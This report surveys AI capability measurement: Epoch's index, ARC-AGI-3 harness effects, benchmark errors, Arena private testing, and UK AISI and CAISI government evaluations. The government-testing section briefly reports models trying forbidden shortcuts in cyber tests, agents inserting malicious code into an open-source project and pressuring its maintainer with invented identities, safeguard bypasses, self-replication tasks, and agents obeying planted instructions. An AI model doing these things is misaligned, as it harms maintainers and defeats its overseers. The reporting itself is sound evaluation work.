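| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
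| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer), the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the two rates cover different periods as well as different kinds of model.

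The paper's older fit gives a similar rate. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 of their units a year, or about 13 points on the public index. This conversion uses the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which is 0.84 units on their scale (1.81 to 2.65) and 20 points on the index. The two fits share much of their data, but their agreement at least suggests that the trend does not depend heavily on the fitting method.

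Other measures also show a speed-up, though its size and timing differ. Epoch AI's earlier analysis estimated that the index grew 90% faster from April 2024 and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the index's launch is that a 5-point gain on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

Because of these intervals, the index is a much better guide to the trend than to which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and both have intervals about 6 points wide. The uncertainty also tends to grow with distance from the two fixed models, since each interval describes a model's position relative to them. Epoch AI says that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and o1 for a little over three months. The claim about GPT-4 is safer because its lead was longer.

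### Whether one number is enough

Using a single capability score means assuming that models differ much more in overall ability than in their particular strengths. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false, and that they chose it because it was the simplest to try. Even so, it works better than one might expect. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, which fell only to 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Ho and colleagues' fitted predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

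High correlations between tests are weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than they look, though, when the models span several years. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so their scores rise together, much as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate because both increase with age. A stricter check would compare models released at about the same time, since differences in specialisation would have more chance to show.

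The paper has some signs of such differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. The general index would be a poor guide for a buyer who needs one of those skills.

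Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. But Epoch AI scales each domain index to match the general one, so the scores can't show whether mathematics has progressed faster than software engineering.

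The index also inherits the weaknesses of its component tests. Developers may report only their more flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own runs and independent leaderboards. They may also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, according to Epoch AI. There is some evidence that developers of the downloadable models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the real gap is wider. The index's values also depend on which tests it includes, so those from Anthropic's internal version, which is built mostly on its own benchmarks, are not comparable with the public ones.

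### Hidden tasks and two harnesses

An index can be no more consistent than the scores that go into it, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their external data generally come from different harnesses. The ARC Prize Foundation avoids much of this problem by running models itself on tasks that it does not publish. It calls these tasks semi-private because companies' servers receive them during a test. Its annual competition uses a separate private set and strictly limits computing. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

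ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who together could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs.

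In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden games, and ARC Prize published both results on the same day. The scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can go on using earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort:

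| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the whole range of effort levels. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

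OpenAI had already complained about the official setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, labelled separately.

The Standard result is better suited to comparing models from different companies, since they all get the same interface. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The Provider Adapter result shows what a customer could get from Astra with the features OpenAI built for it. The difference between Astra's two scores measures the effect of the harness on that model.

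Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which attributes the harness's effect to the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how this comparison spread and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made it.

A uniform harness can still affect models unequally. If a company trained its model to rely on hidden reasoning that persists between requests, a harness that discards that reasoning will hurt the model more than others. ARC Prize answers that a future artificial general intelligence ought to manage under the minimal conditions anyway. That supports using the Standard harness as a test of generality, but the 62.7% is still a poor estimate of the most Astra can do.

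Astra may not be special in this respect. The vendor of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the toolkit's harness, against an official score of 30.16%. The vendor's figure has not been verified. If it is correct, a model with less than half of Astra's Standard score could get a near-perfect score, and the benchmark can no longer rank the strongest models when they use a rich harness.

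### Finding and repairing errors

A benchmark can also produce wrong scores with a perfect setup if some of its questions or answers are wrong. These errors hardly matter while every model fails most of the test, but as models approach a perfect score, the faulty items become a large share of what they still get wrong.

FrontierMath shows how common errors can be even in a carefully made test. Epoch AI commissioned its problems from mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI, and released a corrected second version in June 2026. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Backlist's repost of Epoch AI's announcements, gives the extent of the corrections in its title. So many problems changed that scores from the two versions are not comparable, though this does not mean that 42% of earlier marks were wrong, since an error in a problem need not change whether a model passed. Epoch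 AI published new scores for a selection of notable models with the second version and said that others would follow.

For a linked index, the sound approach is to treat the old and corrected versions of a test as two tests, each with its own difficulty and slope. Models scored on both versions then link them, as with any old test and its replacement.

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model passes if its changes satisfy automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. This is 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI picked the 138 for their high failure rate.

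OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The two faults push scores in opposite directions, and nobody can subtract their effects to recover a true score. OpenAI stopped supporting the benchmark as a measure of frontier programming ability and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the data company Scale AI. Later in 2026 it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro too. No standards body had adopted either benchmark, so one large developer's decision to stop citing them had much of the effect of a formal withdrawal.

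### Averages that change version

Artificial Analysis combines tests more simply. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores, with no estimate of how hard each test is. Readers can easily see where a number comes from, but replacing a test changes the scale. Suppose a model scores 90% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one, for an average of 65%. If the evaluator replaces the easy test with one on which the model scores 20%, the same model's average falls to 30%.

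Such changes are frequent. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 on 16 June, with cost and time per task beside the scores, and had reached version 4.3 by early September. It has to rerun older models on every new set of tests to keep a series going.

The scoring may also change while a test keeps the same name. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one evaluation that uses Gemini 4 Argon as a judge and another that uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers to health questions. When a company retires a judge model, the evaluator needs a replacement, which may be stricter. The number of attempts also ranges from one to four across the list, so some component scores are much noisier than others.

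Within one version of an index, the other columns, such as token use, can be more informative than the ranking. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score at their highest settings, but Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used about 78,000.

### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of its index because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

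Companies may test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had tested many private variants and could choose which one to publish. They counted 27 such variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. A company can use this data to tune its models to visitors' tastes.

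Picking the highest-rated of several variants raises the published rating even if all of them are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical models and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points above the true value.

The operator replied that it had publicly announced its policy on private testing, that any developer could test privately, and that submitting more models is not unfair to competitors. It also objected that the paper's simulation ignored real differences between variants. The reply has some merit, because a company that tests ten different models and releases the one people like best has improved its product, and votes cast after release gradually remove the part of the rating that came from luck. But those votes cannot correct the rating if the company releases a different model from the one it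 tested. Meta had done this with Llama 4. The variant near the top of the ranking was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version ranked far lower.

The operator tightened its policy after the Llama 4 episode. Developers can still test several variants in private, but the public ranking is for models that people can use. That deals with the worst mismatch, though readers still can't tell from a rating how many variants a company tried first.

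### Tracing a score to its source

Most of these problems would be easier to spot if each published score came with a record of who produced it and how. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose such a record and have built a public tool that assembles it from existing sources. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to decide what the record should contain.

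The tool classifies each result by five levels, rather than listing only a model, benchmark and score. The levels are the family of related benchmarks, any composite that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the subset of questions and the scoring rule. For instance, it traces a claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH to the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced part of MATH-500, which is only one member of the MATH family. The tool also flags missing settings such as the prompt template or temperature, shows whether the developer or a third party reported the result, and marks disagreements between reporters.

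Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When a developer and a third party had both reported on the same thing, the third parties supplied only 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers have no second result against which to check nearly all published scores. In 51.9% of the groups of results that came from several organisations, the results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. These groups are a small share of the total and probably unrepresentative, because evaluators tend to repeat popular or disputed tests.

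The tool can work only with what people have published. It can show that a score lacks a temperature setting, but only the evaluator who ran the test can supply one. Reuel and colleagues made every field optional because earlier reporting forms failed when evaluators had to fill in too much by hand. The approach therefore depends on evaluation software saving the settings automatically. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, already produces logs that the underlying database can import.

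## Government testing programmes

Governments hold some of the longest series of results on dangerous capabilities. Britain's AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and its American counterpart, CAISI, has published comparisons of Chinese and American models since September 2025. Both keep many of their tasks secret, which limits what outsiders can check.

### What a state can add, and what it cannot compel

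State bodies can use information that other evaluators can't get. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that state-backed evaluators can build national security information into their tests. Working out how a model might lead to harm often takes highly sensitive knowledge of threat actors and their methods. An institute with that knowledge can better choose tasks that match the obstacles a real attacker faces. The US government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to an opinion piece from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

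Governments fund repeated testing that no customer has ordered. UK AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models. CAISI has a standing instruction from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Such a mandate keeps a series of evaluations going, but a government can redirect the work. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary instructed CAISI to develop guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions.

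Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. AISI gets early access through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and CEPA notes that AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. CAISI also works through agreements, including one with the agency that handles federal purchasing to support evaluation when the government buys AI. That part of its work is close to second-party testing.

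AISI has to ask for access to models, and its publications show how this limits its testing. In 2024 it listed what a good test required, including a version of the model without trained-in refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and access to fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). At the end of 2025 it reported that it still often had no fine-tuning access, and gave this as one reason its results might understate what models can do.

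The institutes can test an open-weight model without permission because anyone can download its parameters. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers with its developer's recommended settings. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which makes them easier for a government to assess in public than the leading American models.

### UK AISI's cyber series

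In AISI's narrow cyber tasks, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system and usually retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. AISI sorts the tasks by the level of expertise a person would need, from technical non-expert to specialist with at least ten years in the field. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at that level, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

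The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives later AISI figures of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. Mythos Preview therefore has two AISI scores on expert-level tasks, so it is safest to compare models using figures from a single publication.

Real attacks involve many steps across several machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens. AISI counts the steps a model completes, so it can compare models that never finish the attack and see when a model is close to finishing.

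| Model | Reported (2026) | Average steps | Attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

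The July rows come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which does not name the strongest US models in its text. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on this range in AISI's July results, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally able and completed nine of their 20 attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six more than a third of the time. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence that the later checkpoint had improved. The first checkpoint could not complete it, and the later one did so in three of ten attempts. A model's place in the series can therefore change without a new model being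 announced, so each entry should name the checkpoint.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, each range is designed to have a route to full control, and nobody defends the system or reacts to alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans ranges with active defences, partly because undefended ones will soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

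The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study tried shortcuts or forbidden actions in cyber tests. Capturing a flag therefore does not always show that a model has the skill being tested.

The permissive conditions that make the tests informative have also caused harm outside the tests. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, 2026).

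### How fast the tasks are lengthening

AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to its narrow tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied annual growth from about 2.8 times to 5.9 times. The February estimate is for the 80% horizon, and the November estimate was eight months at both the 50% and 80% horizons.

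UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the revision of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months as an acceleration. Some of the difference probably arises because the two estimates cover different periods, as with METR's doubling times. The eight-month figure comes from a series that starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the faster rate.

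Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends. AISI said it was too early to tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. Its task suite could hardly have settled the question, because it had no tasks long enough to show where either model starts to fail. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and has few human times for the longest six.

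These results used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But the limit affects the trend. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones did.

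With a budget of 50 million tokens, the frontier time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper. A trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling time would double about every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods. The suite's longest task in May was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation from the fitted curve unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI concludes that the doubling rate partly results from the token budget.

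AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months at the 80% level since late 2024. The agreement is good evidence that rapid growth is not a quirk of one set of tasks, but weaker evidence for the exact rate, because both series use the same method and many of the same models.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI brought its results together in December 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. It covers cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society such as persuasion and emotional dependence. Several of its main series show how far the best models had moved:

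| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks of an hour or more | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | up to 60% above experts |

The last row compares models with people with PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% above them would score about 61%. The self-replication figures come from 11 of the 20 tests in AISI's RepliBench, whose tasks are simpler than the real actions they stand for. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

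AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. It compared two models released six months apart, and an expert needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other to find an attack that worked across many requests about biological misuse. This 40-fold difference shows that determined developers can make safeguards much harder to bypass, but it does not show a general trend, since basic, widely known attacks still worked on other recent systems.

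In the series, AISI plots each model by its first release date, but for some older models it tested a later and perhaps better checkpoint. This can make early models look stronger than they were and progress look slower. AISI also calculates its error bars as if every task were an independent observation, so they are too narrow if several tasks call for the same skill.

The report does not name models or companies, and AISI withheld the details and some of the methods of its high-risk tests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for what it calls selective disclosure, in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and insights into breaking safeguards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the reasons for this as preventing misuse and contamination. These are good reasons to keep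 a biology task secret, but they don't apply to a model's name. AISI said it omitted names because it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. Without the names, outsiders cannot match a point on its charts with the same model's score from METR or Epoch AI.

Outsiders can still check some of the work. AISI has published its Inspect software, the RepliBench paper and a description of its cyber ranges, and anyone can run public benchmarks on open-weight models. For the private tests, outsiders depend on AISI's internal controls. Before AISI staff get access to a model, they write and approve the methods, the kinds of claims they expect to make and a draft report. This makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, but only if AISI follows the plan, which outsiders can't check without seeing it.

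AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists no second edition in entries up to 26 October 2026, but separate posts during the year continued the cyber series, and these do name the models.

### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI's first assessment of this kind, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference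 models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in December. It calls Moonshot AI's model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, but the scores are more mixed. The two models tied at 40% on one cyber benchmark, while on another Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7%. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi scored 93.1%, the highest of all seven models, including GPT-5.

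In May 2026 CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a simpler relative of Epoch AI's formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. The formula has no separate slope for each task, so it assumes that all tasks distinguish strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains and rescaled the abilities so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

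NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* also gives the scores behind the index, including these:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
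| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's own report had put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The scores in the table explain much of the disagreement. V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 on well-known science and mathematics tests but fell well behind on the two tests whose contents had not been made public. Contamination or heavy training for public benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness in abstract reasoning and long programming tasks, and these scores can't separate the two explanations. The eight-month figure also depends on which tests are counted, since an index of mathematics alone would place V4 Pro ahead of Opus 4.6.

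A national body that ranks foreign rivals invites suspicion, and the American government has done little to avoid it. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mandate also singles out models from China. Even careful tests can be one-sided in what they measure. For example, CAISI tests whether models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a model that repeated another government's propaganda could do well on that test.

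CAISI has some answers to the charge of bias. It fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results for V4 Pro, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a faulty setup. It also reported in 2026 that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. The scores therefore deserve more confidence than the political statements around them, especially where another country's institute has tested the same model.

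### When several institutes test one model

UK AISI also tested V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the narrow tasks. On "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber skills. AISI used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could compare the gap with its internal results from 2025, when open models had trailed by six to ten months.

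AISI's five-month gap and CAISI's eight-month gap are compatible because AISI looked for the closest individual model in one field, while CAISI estimated general ability across five fields and compared it with a trend line. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow tasks, and CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens on its cyber tasks. AISI did little to draw out the open models' full ability, which may have made its gap slightly too wide. Its token limit seems to have mattered less, because the closest matches stayed the same when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks.

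Joint tests don't automatically remove such differences. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The report on o1 (NIST, 2024) describes a separate method for the American institute's cyber tests, which used a set of tasks called Cybench. Two institutes can learn a good deal about a model this way, but their scores don't form a single series.

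The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China has its own institute, according to CEPA, but is not a member. In July 2025 AISI announced a joint testing exercise to improve methods of checking agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

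The Network has since produced guidance that evaluators must align factors such as inference settings and scoring criteria before they can compare results. For instance, CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores for the same model, which CAISI attributes to its prompt, harness and token budget.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 came closer to a common measurement. The two institutes used AISI's range with its usual limit of 100 million tokens, so they could compare Kimi K3 directly with the earlier models. They also gave it 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

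The institutes could run only some tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, whose weights were not yet public. Kimi K3's position on CAISI's cyber index is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' positions.

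## Trials with people and records of real work

The tests described so far mostly measure models working alone on tasks that a program can score. They don't show whether a model helps people get more done, or do more harm, than they could without it. Checking a model's answers may use up the time it saves, and code that passes every test may still be code nobody wants to maintain. Lee points out that goals at work often change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

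In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use an AI system, or for which tasks, and compare the results with and without it. Random assignment should spread skill, effort and difficulty evenly between the two groups, so if the results differ by more than luck would explain, the AI probably caused the difference. A task test measures what a model achieved, but not what people would have achieved without it. The findings of a trial apply directly only to the people, tools and work it covered.

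### Developers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Randomising tasks rather than people let METR compare each developer's work with and without AI, which matters in such a small group.

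The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval, 2% to 39% longer). Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The interval almost reaches zero, so the trial is better evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown of any particular size. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left the models less to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Someone writing a small program in an unfamiliar language might have had a quite different result. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured probably matters more in the long run, since they had just worked both with and without AI and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

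METR began a larger trial in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, and that its estimates of the time saved were too low.

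It had good reason to think so, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time on five of them and save nothing on the rest. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial records a saving of 50% on two tasks out of seven, or 14% on average. Randomisation can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

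The problem also gets worse as the tools improve. If developers hold back more tasks each year, repeated trials of the same design could show a flat effect while the real effect grew. Some developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so it was no longer clear how long any one task had taken.

METR therefore decided to change its design. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as another source of evidence. Transcripts come from ordinary work, so nobody has to give up AI to produce them. But they don't show how long the same task would have taken without AI, so someone still has to estimate that.

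### Trials of misuse and persuasion

Assessments of biological risk often depend on how much a model could help a novice, which knowledge tests such as SecureBio's don't measure directly. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial on this question in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 novices in the trial attempted a set of biology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet.

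The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, was completing all the core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so one finisher more or fewer would have changed the comparison noticeably. With so few finishers, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the AI group's completion rate had been more than three times the internet group's.

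Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and help that more than doubles the success rate. The estimate uses more of the data than the primary endpoint does, but it deserves less weight because they chose the analysis after the trial.

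The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not get most novices through the laboratory work, but only weak evidence that the models gave no help. Models were already outscoring experts on written biology questions at the time, so the trial also shows that a high score on a knowledge test doesn't necessarily mean a model can enable novices to do practical work.

Persuasion is easier to study with people because the outcome can be as simple as a changed opinion or a donation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint from AISI and Oxford, compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debate champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is a stricter measure than a survey opinion because the donor gives up money.

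This design replaces a human expert with AI, whereas the laboratory trial gave AI to people who lacked expertise. The threefold advantage over canvassers therefore isn't directly comparable to the 1.4-fold improvement among novices. The canvasser result also doesn't show what would happen in a real campaign, where people can ignore a message and rival campaigns can use the same systems.

### Keeping up with the models

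Researchers rarely run a series of trials with people across generations of models. At the $150 an hour METR paid in its first developer trial, 246 two-hour tasks cost about $74,000 in pay alone. Some models become outdated in less time than it took to run and publish the laboratory trial. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out in that period. METR can often rerun its task suite on an older model, but researchers can't repeat a trial with last year's participants under the same conditions, because those people have since learned the task and got used to better tools.

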